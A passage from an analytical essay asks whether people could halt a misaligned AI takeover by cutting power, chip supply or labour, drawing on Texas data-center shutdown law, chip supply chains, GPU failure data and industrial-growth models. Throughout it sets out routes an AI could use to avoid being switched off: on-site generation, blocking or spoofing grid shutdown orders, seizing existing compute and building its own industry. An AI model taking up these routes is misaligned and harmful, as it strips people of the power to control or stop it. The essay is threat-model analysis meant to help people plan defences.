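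Much also depends on how much computing one copy needs. Byrnes expects future AI to be efficient enough to match a person on about one chip. If so, one solar-powered server could run eight copies. If one copy needed a hundred servers, it would need 2.5 hectares of panels and a much larger crew of robots before it could do anything. The critic expected the first AI systems able to transform the world to need considerably more computing than Byrnes expects, and thought that if superintelligent AIs could run on personal computers, people would already have lost control.

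Byrnes's example is a good answer to the claim that an AI that killed everyone would soon stop running because the power would fail. To keep running, it would need some working robots, a few servers and a modest number of solar panels. But the example assumes robots that can repair each other, which today's robots can't reliably do. It also leaves out human resistance. An AI still fighting for control would have to protect its panels from people who wanted to smash them.

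If the AI controlled people by running payment systems, armies and research laboratories, reducing it to a few solar-powered servers would take away most of that control. It might still be able to plan, hide and start again, so cutting off the large data centers would give people more time, but they would still have to find the remaining copies.

### Who can switch off a data center

The staff of a data center can switch off its servers or its electrical supply. The local utility can open the circuit breakers at the substation that serves the data center. The regional grid operator can order the utility to do so, under rules that regulators and legislators have set. Only the staff can turn off the backup generators.

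Texas has gone furthest in writing such a procedure into law. Senate Bill 6, which took effect in June 2025, covers large electricity users, generally those that need at least 75 MW at one site. Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* describes the law's "so-called 'kill switch'", which lets the state's grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), remotely disconnect data centers when the grid is under extreme stress.

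The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* requires utilities to have a procedure, including any necessary equipment, for cutting the power use of large customers during "firm load shed", when the grid is so short of power that operators have to disconnect paying customers. The requirement applies only to customers who connected after 31 December 2025, and it exempts certain critical industrial users and natural gas facilities. A data center that connected earlier may therefore lack the equipment.

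A separate rule covers data centers with enough backup generation to meet at least half their demand. Once ERCOT has used up the other emergency services it can buy on the market, except those that stabilise the grid's frequency, it may direct the utility to make the data center either reduce its demand or run its own generators. The data center can therefore comply by starting its generators, which would keep the AI running.

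The law also sets up a voluntary programme that pays large customers to use less power in an expected emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice. This would be of little use against an AI that people urgently wanted to stop.

The strictest rules apply to data centers that share a grid connection with an existing power station. The Public Utility Commission of Texas, the state regulator, decided its first such case in July 2026. According to White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*, the commission let a planned 260 MW AI data center connect next to a wind farm, on condition that the data center could shut down completely within 30 minutes of an emergency instruction. A neighbouring data center already had a similar duty, so ERCOT could now order the two to cut their combined power use by 525.5 MW.

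The companies objected that this was about twice the wind farm's capacity, and that such fast shutdowns could damage servers and lose data. The commission replied that if only one data center stopped, the other would absorb the wind farm's power before it reached the grid. It also ruled that the grid's needs came before the risk to the hardware, which the companies had accepted in return for a faster connection. ERCOT must give at least an hour's warning when feasible. Wilden (2026), in *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*, reports that the order could become an early template for similar sites.

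This is evidence that officials will order expensive computers shut down at short notice. But they were planning for electricity shortages, which operators can measure and which usually pass within hours or days. Senate Bill 6 does not let ERCOT disconnect a data center because the software running there is dangerous. A governor, court or president would need other legal authority to order that, though the utility could use the same breakers.

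### Other controls in Texas

Texas has also created a more routine way to reduce a data center's power. Under a framework the commission approved in June 2026, a new site may get less guaranteed grid power than it wants. It can ask for more if it agrees to follow ERCOT's dispatch instructions at all times, including instructions to cut its use (Mondaq, *PUCT Approves “Batch Zero” Framework*, 2026). This would make cutting the site's power an ordinary part of running the grid, at least above the guaranteed amount. The site could instead pair its demand with on-site generation.

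Cutting power to several large data centers at once can disrupt the grid, because generators suddenly produce too much and the frequency rises. Data centers may also disconnect without any order when they detect a disturbance and switch to backup power. In July the Texas Public Utility Commission approved rules on "ride-through", the ability to stay connected during such disturbances (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC approves 'ride-through' rules for data centers*). Operators who wanted to shut down many sites would probably have to do it in stages or reduce generation at the same time.

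The state can also refuse to connect new data centers. In August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of those waiting for a connection. According to Pillsbury, a law firm, the state must refuse projects that fail to meet its requirements, but the commission has let ERCOT keep processing applications during the audit. The queue of large users was then 474 GW (DiGangi 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). It probably includes many duplicates, since Senate Bill 6 requires applicants to disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state.

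On 18 September the commission adopted final standards for connecting large electricity users. They were softer than its March proposal, with no non-refundable fee and more time for projects to start using power. Refusing or delaying connections could slow an AI's growth over several years, but it would not affect an AI that already had enough computers.

### The rules outside Texas

Other American regions have different rules. PJM, the grid operator for much of the Midwest and the East Coast, wanted large new users to secure extra power or risk losing supply first in an emergency. Federal regulators rejected this part of its plan, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. They said state officials must decide which customers lose power first. PJM can still open a registry of large users on 12 October 2026, which should at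 least help it locate them.

David Rosner, a member of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), said that data centers without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers, but that state regulators would have to write the rules. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) describes six regional grid operators' proposals, which use similar tools but differ on when large users must cut their demand. An AI running in several regions could therefore keep working in one while officials in another were still deciding what they were allowed to do. The problem would be worse across national borders.

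### Power plants on site

The grid operator may be unable to cut power to a data center that has its own power plant. The Texas wind farm site has two data centers that ERCOT can order to shut down, but it also has 933 MW of off-grid gas turbines under construction. The turbines could supply nearly twice as much power as those data centers have to give up in an emergency. The connection standards in Senate Bill 6 apply to customers who ask to connect to the grid, so they presumably don't cover the off-grid part of the site.

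Other companies are also paying for their own supply. Microsoft has announced a 2 GW data center in Pecos, Texas, and will fund all of its energy infrastructure, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. This doesn't necessarily mean the data center will run independently of the grid, but the Texas framework encourages on-site generation. The 30-minute shutdown rule is intended to make data centers easier to switch off, but White & Case suggest that it could lead developers to build long-duration storage and fully separate power systems.

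A site powered by gas turbines still depends on people. Staff have to maintain the turbines, which also need a continuous supply of fuel. Most gas plants store little or none, so a pipeline company could stop the turbines by closing a valve. They might take anywhere from minutes to a few days to stop, depending on where the valve was and how much gas remained in the pipe. Using turbines instead of the grid shifts the ability to cut off electricity from a public grid operator with an established procedure to a pipeline company and the data center's owner. These companies may have no procedure for such a request, and the owner would have a strong reason to refuse it.

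Solar panels and batteries on site would weaken this leverage further, since they need no fuel deliveries. A nuclear plant could run for a year or more without new fuel, but it would still need skilled operators. Building any of these takes time, partly because of long waits for equipment, so gas is likely to be the main way to avoid relying on the grid for the next few years.

### Automation in the control room

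Automation could reduce the need for human operators even if the data center stays on the grid. Una described some coal plants whose controls had hardly changed since the 1950s and others that already used neural networks to adjust themselves. Software calculates many of the instructions that grid operators send to power stations, and the 2026 Texas framework will require some data centers to follow such instructions too. People still supervise the system, handle unusual failures and repair the equipment. If AI took over supervision and the handling of failures, a strike by control-room staff might have little effect until equipment broke, which could still happen quite soon on a large grid.

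Greater automation could also make it harder to cut power to particular sites. A remote switch works only if the operator's order reaches it, and an AI that had broken into the control system might block the order or falsely show that the power was off. A utility can guard against this by keeping breakers that its crews can open by hand and giving the crews a way to confirm orders without using the same computers. These precautions cost little compared with a data center, but the utility would have to take them before the AI had a reason to interfere.

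## Chips: how long existing hardware lasts and who can make more

Cutting off electricity could stop a data center within days. Refusing to supply new accelerators works far more slowly but is harder to get around, because many companies can sell gas turbines or solar panels, while only a handful can do the hardest steps in making a leading accelerator.

### From quartz to accelerator

Accelerators are made from quartz, which refiners turn into silicon and purify until less than about one atom in a billion is anything else. Wafer makers melt the silicon in crucibles made of very pure quartz, much of which comes from mines around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. They pull a single crystal from the melt and slice it into wafers. Two Japanese firms, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, make about half of the world's wafers.

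A chip factory, or fab, then builds circuits on each wafer one layer at a time. It coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, projects a pattern onto it (a step called lithography), and etches away or fills in the parts the pattern marks. A leading chip has dozens of layers, and a wafer spends several months in the fab.

The finest chip layers require extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of machines that print with it. Each machine makes the light by firing a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, and its mirrors come from one German firm, Zeiss. Even the best fabs rely on ASML's engineers to install the machines and help maintain them. Dylan Patel, who runs the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, said in a 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, that he expects ASML to be the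 main limit on the growth of AI computing by 2030.

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all leading accelerators. Each accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that can feed it data fast enough, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this in large quantities. Kandek (2026), in notes on the Patel interview, describes a memory shortage that will last several years, partly because new factories take about two years to build. The last big step is packaging, mounting the processor and its memory side by side on a shared base. TSMC does much of this too. Ajinomoto, a Japanese company, makes almost all of the insulating film in the base.

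How soon the supply of new accelerators stopped would depend on where people broke this chain. If TSMC closed its fabs, new accelerators would run out within months. If ASML stopped selling machines, existing fabs would keep running and only planned ones would be affected. If ASML withdrew its engineers, the effect would probably be somewhere in between, as machines broke down and went unrepaired.

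Governments have already used this kind of leverage. Under American pressure, the Netherlands has never let ASML sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China. This has slowed Chinese firms down, but they still make AI chips with older equipment.

An AI could also accept worse technology. It could use older fabs, or machines that draw patterns with an electron beam instead of ultraviolet light. These machines are far too slow for a company that has to sell millions of chips at a profit, but an AI that wanted only a few thousand might tolerate them. It would still need wafers, chemicals and someone who knew how to run the process.

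### Knowledge that nobody has written down

In their debate about self-sufficient AI, Cotra and Lee discussed what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. Lee thought it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the fabs. He said thousands of people in Taiwan each know something very specific, such as which settings keep a particular machine from causing a particular problem.

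Cotra answered that developers would already have trained AI systems on this work, because automating it is profitable. They would use reinforcement learning, in which a system practises a task and receives a reward for doing it well. She also argued, as she does about robots, that AI could learn the work by reading about it and trying it.

Her first answer seems the stronger one because it doesn't require anyone to plot. A chipmaker that wanted more output would teach an AI what its engineers know, and people would lose a source of leverage as a side effect. Clara Collier pointed out that companies trying to make chips in America already struggle to find trained staff, which gives them another reason to train an AI. But TSMC guards its methods closely and might insist on a system it alone controls. A misaligned AI elsewhere would then have to steal that system or persuade TSMC to work for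 it.

The second answer is limited by how long it takes to process a wafer. An AI that changed an early step might wait months to learn whether the finished chips were any better. Engineers get results sooner by sending test wafers through only a few steps. An AI could run many such tests at once, but it would still have to wait for the results.

It is unclear how much of the work machines already do, and neither Cotra nor Lee had a figure for TSMC. Lee guessed that most routine tasks inside fabs are automatic, and that people are there, including at night, because machines sometimes need fixing. That fits how leading fabs operate. Vehicles on overhead rails carry wafers between machines in sealed boxes, and software decides where each box goes next. People still repair and clean the machines, replace worn parts and work out why a batch has failed. TSMC employs more than 80,000 people, though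 many of them never enter a fab. A fab may therefore need few people on the floor at any moment but still stop soon after they all leave.

### How fast accelerators fail

The most widely quoted failure figures come from Meta, which trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs in 2024. Meta's count, reproduced by supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood, lists 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days. Meta traced 148 of them to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' memory. At that pace, about 9 percent of the GPUs would have such a fault in a year. A news report carried by SpaceDaily gave 9 percent as the annual failure rate and cited two critics who think AI chips realistically last two or three years.

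Even if 9 percent of accelerators failed each year, they would last longer than that. Without replacements, 91 percent would still be running after one year, 83 percent after two, and half after about seven.

The true loss is probably smaller, because most interruptions don't destroy a chip. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures, cites two earlier measurements of how often engineers could restart a failed job on the same hardware. They could do so after 22.7 percent of failures across 19 large jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, and after 73 percent in a study of 256 GPUs. A fault that clears on restart may still come back. The anonymous compilation *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate* puts permanent losses at 2.5 to 6 percent a year, with 4 percent as its central guess, but notes that no source reports the rate directly. At 4 percent, half the accelerators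 would still work after 17 years if they didn't wear out first.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives newer data from Meta. A job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. GPU memory caused 22.9 percent of them and faulty GPU computation 7.4 percent. Assuming the usual eight GPUs per server, that comes to about 3 percent of GPUs a year, a third of the Llama 3 rate. The researchers attribute the lower rate to their own repairs and the quick removal of malfunctioning GPUs, so an AI without good maintenance might do worse. They also expect a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs, nearly three times as many per GPU as in this job, so the 3 percent figure is uncertain.

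The worst figure comes from IBM, whose AI clusters have a hardware failure rate of 2 to 5 percent a month, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). Many of these failures need repair by the vendor. If every failure were permanent, half the machines would be gone in 14 months to three years. But vendors do repair machines, often by replacing a part other than the accelerator.

Failures are also spread unevenly across machines, which average rates don't show. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Predict, Prioritize*, ranked the servers in a cluster of several thousand GPUs by how likely they were to fail. The 5 percent ranked most likely to fail went on to have 64 percent of the failures. An AI that lost its least reliable machines early would lose the rest more slowly, at least until they began to wear out with age.

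Nobody knows how long the newest chips will last. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* says estimates have converged on one to three years, and cites an unnamed Google architect who blamed heat and electrical stress. Sean Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traces the three-year limit to an anonymous investor's Twitter post, which quoted an architect whom a research firm had probably paid for an interview. As counterevidence, he cites the American supercomputer Titan, where over 95 percent of the best-cooled GPUs still worked after three years. After six years, survival in the same racks ranged from above 90 percent in the coolest positions to just over 60 percent in the warmest. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s, GPUs that went on sale in 2020.

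Titan's GPUs drew much less power than today's, and newer GPUs do seem more prone to memory errors. *Leto* cites a finding that Nvidia's H100 has 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as the older A100, possibly because it has more memory. These chips have spare rows of memory to replace bad ones, but once the spares run out, the next such fault may be permanent. Still, the Titan data are measurements, while the architect's remark is a guess. The five to seven years that AI Impacts assumed looks like a reasonable, slightly cautious figure for a whole stock of accelerators.

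### What breaks before the accelerators do

An accelerator is useless if the equipment around it fails. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DumpsterCluster*, bought 128 second-hand V100s, a GPU that Nvidia released before the A100, and ran them for a year. They weeded out bad units first. During the year they logged 58 incidents and cleared 50 of them with a reset. They had to replace eight parts: five CPUs (the ordinary processors that run each server), two network cards and only one GPU. If all 16 servers had two CPUs, about one CPU in six failed, compared with one GPU in 128.

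Something similar happened at Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois with 1,168 GPUs. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, counted eight outages of the whole system in about two and a half years. GPUs caused none of them. Networks caused three, the file system two, maintenance two, and a tornado that disturbed the power supply caused the other.

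Individual network parts rarely fail. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from the Chinese company Alibaba, where 0.057 percent of the links between servers and their nearest switches fail in a month, or about 0.7 percent a year. The switches have serious faults at almost the same rate. But one failed switch can cut off every server in a rack unless a second switch can take over, as in Alibaba's design.

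Cooling caused only 0.3 percent of the interruptions in Meta's newer job, but Meta had staff to look after the pumps, filters and chillers, so that figure is a poor guide to an abandoned data center. If the cooling stopped, the accelerators would overheat and shut themselves down within minutes. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that in a ByteDance cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs, 13 percent of fault reports concerned the building or its environment, 41 percent hardware and 46 percent software. An AI could deal with most of the software faults by itself, but the other faults would often need physical repairs.

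The technicians matter more than the spare parts. At a failure rate of 4 percent a year, a site with 100,000 accelerators would lose about 11 a day. A small crew could pull the dead ones and replace them with working ones from other broken servers. Without a crew, a server would have only a 38 percent chance of still having all eight accelerators working after three years. The AI could rewrite its software to run on seven, but a dead CPU would make all eight of a server's accelerators unusable.

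A ban on new chips would, by itself, leave the crew in place and give the AI's owner plenty of time to stock up on fans, CPUs and cables, which are much easier to buy than accelerators.

### Better software on fewer chips

Hardware wears out, but developers keep finding ways to do the same work with less of it. An AI that lost 9 percent of its accelerators each year would have to get about 10 percent more work out of each remaining one every year to make up for the loss. If it lost 4 percent a year, it would need about 4 percent more.

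Past gains have been far larger. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the same hardware can do 2.8 times as much each year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested the main algorithmic inventions on small models and could account for less than a hundredfold gain between 2012 and 2023, or at most about 1.5 times a year. They concluded that much of the rest appears only when developers use a lot of computing. An AI with a shrinking stock of chips couldn't count on those gains.

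The table shows how much useful computing an AI would have after three years without new chips, counting its starting amount as 1. The first row assumes progress almost stops. The last column uses the low end of IBM's range and treats every failure as permanent.

| Software gain per year | 4% of accelerators lost a year | 9% lost a year | 2% lost a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
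| 1.5 times | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 2.8 times | 19 | 17 | 11 |

The AI ends up with less than it started with only if hardware fails at the very high rate and software barely improves. Those two estimates concern training, but an AI in the middle of a takeover would care more about how many copies of itself its chips could run. The evidence on that is less exact but supports the same conclusion. Patel argues that an H100 is worth more now than three years ago because it can produce more text from GPT-5.4 than it could from GPT-4, and the text is much better. He has seen AI companies rent H100s for two to three years at $2.40 an hour, when providing one costs about $1.40 an hour.

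These gains came from large research teams that could use a growing supply of chips for experiments. An AI doing the research alone, on a fixed supply, would have less computing left for everything else. The gains also can't continue forever. But an AI needs very little progress to make up for the chips that fail, so these limits would have to slow its research drastically for a chip ban to have much effect within a few years.

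Old chips also become expensive to run. Cao and colleagues ran a language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on 128 V100s, but eight of Nvidia's newer B200s produced about 25 times as much text. The old chips also used far more electricity per word. This would seriously handicap an AI competing against rivals with new hardware, or one whose power people had already cut.

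### Does a takeover need growth?

At the 9 percent annual rate, the AI would lose less than 5 percent of its accelerators during a six-month takeover, even if people stopped every fab on the first day. So a chip ban alone can't stop a takeover that takes months.

One reply is that an AI has to grow to take over, and a ban would prevent that growth even if it destroyed nothing. Early in 2026, Patel estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic each had data centers using about 2 to 2.5 GW, and he expected both to reach 5 GW or more by the end of the year. A company that lost its supply of new chips in January would have ended the year with about half the computing it had planned. If its rivals kept doubling every year, after three years it would have an eighth of their computing, ignoring any difference in software.

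But an AI can gain a lot of computing power without any new chips, because it rarely starts with all the existing ones. An AI that began on 5 percent of its developer's accelerators could expand twentyfold by taking over the rest, either secretly or with the approval of managers who found it useful. It could also rent more. Patel describes how, when contracts for older GPUs expire, the GPUs go to whoever will pay the most, so an AI with money could outbid ordinary businesses. To prevent this, people would have to control who uses existing chips as well as who makes new ones.

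How many more chips a misaligned AI needs depends on how it plans to take over. If, as Kokotajlo argues, gaining political influence can take much less than speeding up the economy, an AI seeking influence might start with enough computing power. An AI that planned to outproduce the human economy would need many more chips, both to think and to control its robots. A chip ban would obstruct this second plan, and might do so for years if no other country made up the shortfall.

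A ban on all new accelerators would also limit the AI systems people relied on for defence. If a misaligned AI already had more computing power than those systems, freezing the supply would preserve its lead. A ban aimed only at the misaligned AI would avoid this problem, but people would first have to know which system was misaligned.

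## How fast AI could build its own industry

People can withhold power, chips and labour from an AI only until it can supply them itself. To do that it would need robots, factories and power stations, and many people expect these to take long enough to build that there would be years to stop the AI. The number of years depends mostly on how much of this industry exists when the AI starts building, and on how long the industry takes to double in size (its doubling time).

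### Three stages

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe three stages of growth once AI can do nearly all intellectual work. They wrote it for Forethought, a research institute in Oxford that studies the effects of advanced AI.

In the first stage, AI has no good robots, so it directs people. Workers might wear cameras and earpieces, and people who had lost desk jobs would move to factories and building sites. Davidson and Hadshar argue that physical output could rise about tenfold within a few years. In the second stage, robots replace the human workers, and robot factories build more robot factories. Davidson and Hadshar think this industry could copy itself about once a year with today's physical technology. The last stage is nanotechnology, in which microscopic machines assemble things from molecules and copy themselves in days or weeks.

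The tenfold figure looks optimistic. If about half of all workers already do mostly physical jobs, moving everyone else into such jobs would only double the physical workforce. The remaining factor of five would have to come from better methods, longer machine hours and faster construction. People would still be doing all the manual work at this stage, so they could stop the AI by refusing to do it, but they would lose that option during the second stage.

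For the later doublings, Davidson and Hadshar rely on Wright's law, the observation that a product's cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time total production doubles. If robots followed it, each doubling would make the next one faster. The estimate for nanotechnology also draws on living things, some of which copy themselves within days. The one-year figure is much better supported, because it can be checked against data on what factories buy and produce.

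### Why a robot economy might double in a year

The most thorough check comes from Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder calculated how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work and it reinvested everything it made. The calculation uses the American government's 2017 tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others.

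A robot that costs $30,000 and works around the clock in place of a person paid $30 an hour would earn back its price in about six weeks. The economy as a whole would double much more slowly, because it would also have to copy its buildings, machine tools, metalworks and power stations. If it added capacity at a continuous rate of *g* a year, it would double in 0.69/*g* years. Binder's rate for factories working their present hours is 0.56, which gives a doubling time of about 15 months.

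The first part of Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* tests other assumptions. In the table, factories run day and night with normal pauses for maintenance, and each row adds a complication to the one above it.

| Assumption | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Robots and computing cost nothing | 0.8 years |
| The economy has to make its robots and computers | 0.9 years |
| Mining gets harder and fossil fuels have to be replaced | 1.0 years |
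| Equipment takes a month to become useful and buildings six | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 2.2 years |

The result is fairly robust. If robots cost ten times as much and replacing a worker took ten times as much computing, the economy in the second row would still double in about a year and a half. The result also requires no new inventions beyond the AI and the robots. But the calculation begins after machines have learned to do every job, and Cotra and Lee disagree about that earlier step. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), similarly complained that Binder had shown such an explosion was possible but had said very little about how likely it was.

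Other models give slower growth. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* cites work by Epoch AI in which general-purpose robots costing under $10,000 raise economic growth to 30 percent a year. At that rate, output would double in about 2.6 years.

Today's economy is also poorly suited to rapid growth because it produces a lot of meals, haircuts and houses but few machine tools. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that energy production could not double within two years of full automation even if people reinvested as much as possible. He expects the first doubling to take about four years and the second about two.

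Robots would multiply much faster than power stations because the economy starts with so few robots. In a faster version of the model, in which factories run day and night, there are over 20 million robots after about four years, more than enough for an AI that needed the equivalent of ten million workers. Energy production roughly quadruples in that time, so people would almost certainly notice the boom, though they might have no reason to see it as a threat.

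### What builders manage now

In Binder's model, a new building takes six months on average to become useful. Some factories go up that quickly, but a lot of the infrastructure AI depends on takes much longer. The first three rows below come from Denain and Rivière, and the others are rough figures based on recent projects and order books.

| What has to be built or delivered | Time |
|---|---|
| New factory in China | 6 to 9 months at best, usually 10 to 12 |
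| American car factory, converted | 6 to 10 months |
| New factory in most Western countries | 2 years or more |
| Chip factory | About 2 years in Taiwan, nearly 3 in Japan, 3 to 4 in the United States |
| Large AI data center | 4 months inside an existing building, 1 to 3 years on open land |
| Solar farm | About a year |
| Gas power station | 2 to 3 years, often after a wait of several years for a large turbine |
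| Large transformer | 2 to 4 years from order to delivery |
| Nuclear reactor | 5 to 6 years in China, 10 or more in the United States |

Tesla's Shanghai car factory is the best-known example of fast construction. It produced its first trial cars eight months after builders broke ground. The data center that Elon Musk's company xAI set up in four months in 2024 is also exceptional. xAI installed 100,000 GPUs in an empty factory in Memphis, so it didn't have to put up a building.

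An AI that wanted to make its own chips would face the longer waits in the table and the problem of unwritten know-how. It could avoid many of those waits by taking over existing chip factories and power stations. The build times therefore limit how fast an AI could expand its industry, but we can't tell from them how long it would need to capture existing industry.

Wartime production shows how fast governments can expand manufacturing when money hardly matters. Denain and Rivière calculate that American fighter aircraft production grew 2.8 times a year during the Second World War, doubling every eight months, compared with 1.25 times a year before. American tank production doubled in under six months, and Soviet tank production in about thirteen months. Car factories could switch to tanks because they already had the workers and most of the machinery, but America had almost no synthetic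 rubber industry to convert, and building one took four years even with huge government spending.

Converted car factories could also produce robots quickly, though estimates of how many differ enormously. Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, argues that output could reach a billion a year within five years, because car factories already handle enough material. They make about 90 million cars a year at 1.5 tonnes each, which is equivalent to a billion robots weighing 135 kilograms. If he is right that costs fall by 20 percent with each doubling of output, a thousandfold increase would lower the price of a robot from $100,000 to about $10,000.

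Denain and Rivière looked at the supply of parts instead. A robot needs a precision gearbox, called a reducer, at each major joint, and the world now makes only enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand exploded at the end of 2027, they think output could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, but would need unusual luck to exceed 15 million. Their figure is around a hundredth of Todd's, though it covers three years instead of five. It seems the better guide, since a car factory with plenty of steel still can't make robot joints without reducers. But it may be too low for the later years, because they left out robots that help build other robots.

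The workforce would be small. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories with room to assemble 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 40,000 people to build and 40,000 to 120,000 to run, not counting the people who make the parts.

### Which delays could shrink

Many of the waits in the table are queues. A turbine maker can build more production lines, and a government that wants a power station badly enough can approve it in a week. A rich buyer can pay someone else for their place in the queue. Better planning would also help, because construction sites lose a lot of time waiting for parts, inspectors and decisions. An AI with plenty of money and skill could probably remove most of these delays, especially in a country whose government supported it.

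Delays in learning are harder to remove. To find out whether a robot's elbow will last five years, an engineer has to wear one out, although a test rig can do this faster than ordinary use. A more intelligent system might predict test results better and so need fewer tests, but it would still have to run some.

Chemical reactions, heating and cooling also limit how fast things can be made. Concrete takes about four weeks to reach its intended strength. A chip is made in hundreds of steps, most of which can't start until the one before is finished. The fourth part of Binder's series lists some of the slowest steps in building a bare-bones solar power system. Purifying copper with electric current takes about a week, firing porcelain insulators takes a day, and cooling a steel billet takes most of a day.

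These minimum times are days or weeks, while the actual waits are months or years. Binder concludes that robots could in principle double a solar power system every few weeks, using thin plastic panels designed to last only one year. This is far beyond current practice, since today's panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, and Binder's design needs a kind of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale. He also warns that robots and chips have longer supply chains than energy and might hold growth back more. His result suggests that physics doesn't guarantee people years in which to act. Any such guarantee would have to come from engineering problems and human institutions, which an AI might be able to get around.

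### Counting the doublings

Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, enough to turn 10,000 robots into just over 10 million. That would take ten years at one doubling a year, or two and a half years at one every three months.

The number of robots the AI starts with matters as much as how fast that number grows. The next table shows how long it would take to reach 10 million robots, assuming each could do a full human job. The first row starts from the roughly 54,000 humanoids that manufacturers have produced since the start of 2025. This overstates the AI's starting position, since most of those robots can't do useful work.

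| Robots at the start | Doublings needed | One a year | One every six months | One every three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54,000 | 7.5 | 7.5 years | 3.8 years | 1.9 years |
| 1 million | 3.3 | 3.3 years | 1.7 years | 10 months |
| 5 million | 1 | 1 year | 6 months | 3 months |

If an AI waited until companies had built 5 million robots, it would need only one more doubling. People who had expected to have seven years, based on today's stock of robots, would instead have one year, or perhaps three months.

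The growth may not be steady either. Humanoid production has recently doubled about every six months, but Denain and Rivière call that trend anomalous because it began from almost nothing. Production of robotic arms, a much older industry, takes about eight years to double. If Wright's law shortened the doubling time, the early doublings would take up most of the time. For example, if the first doubling took a year and each later one took 20 percent less time than the one before, ten doublings would take about four and a half years, and the last would take seven weeks. Builders would also have to learn to put up factories in weeks.

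How late people could act also depends on what they withheld. If they noticed the danger when the AI had a tenth of the robots it needed, the number of robots would still have to double about 3.3 times. If it doubled every year, refusing to sell the AI new chips might still slow it down a good deal. If it doubled every three months, the AI would have all its robots in ten months, before a chip ban had much effect. Cutting off its electricity could still work in either case, unless it had built its own supply.

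### The case for slow change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think economic change on this scale will take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing new AI methods, building products with them, and getting people to use those products. New methods can appear very quickly, but adoption is only as fast as the changes in people, companies and laws.

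Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical parallel is electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they had also redesigned their buildings, the layout of their machines and the way people worked, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that developers expand AI systems cautiously when the task is dangerous, however good the software is. A self-driving car, for example, has to learn partly on real roads, where mistakes can kill people.

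Robot makers also need customers. Melonee Wise, a former chief product officer at the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum in *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* that demand was a bigger problem than manufacturing. Existing suppliers could support tens or hundreds of thousands of humanoids, but someone has to find enough work that the robots do well.

Binder replies that AI workers would spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or trains, because an employer can give a skilled worker a job without first redesigning the factory. He also points out that people took up generative AI faster than personal computers or the internet. The argument is stronger for office work than for physical work, since downloading a program is much easier than installing a robot.

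He adds that a few years of slow adoption are "a rounding error" beside the uncertainty about when human-level AI will arrive. That may be fair when forecasting the date of the explosion, but those years could be nearly all the time people have to stop an AI that already exists.

Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that most businesses will change slowly, but an AI building its own industry would not need most businesses to change. It might need only one region with cheap energy and a friendly government, where it could design factories for robots from the start and avoid the conversion that took factory owners decades. The historical evidence comes from thousands of firms making separate decisions, so it applies less well to a single organisation that controls the money, land and workforce. Such a project would still have to buy turbines, reducers and chip-making machines from the slower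 outside economy.

### Skipping the factories

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks a sufficiently intelligent AI would design proteins that assemble themselves into tiny machines instead of building ordinary factories. In his account, it would order the DNA that encodes them from companies that make DNA to specification, and somebody who was paid or tricked would mix the ingredients. The first machines would build better ones, which could multiply unnoticed until they were ready to kill everyone.

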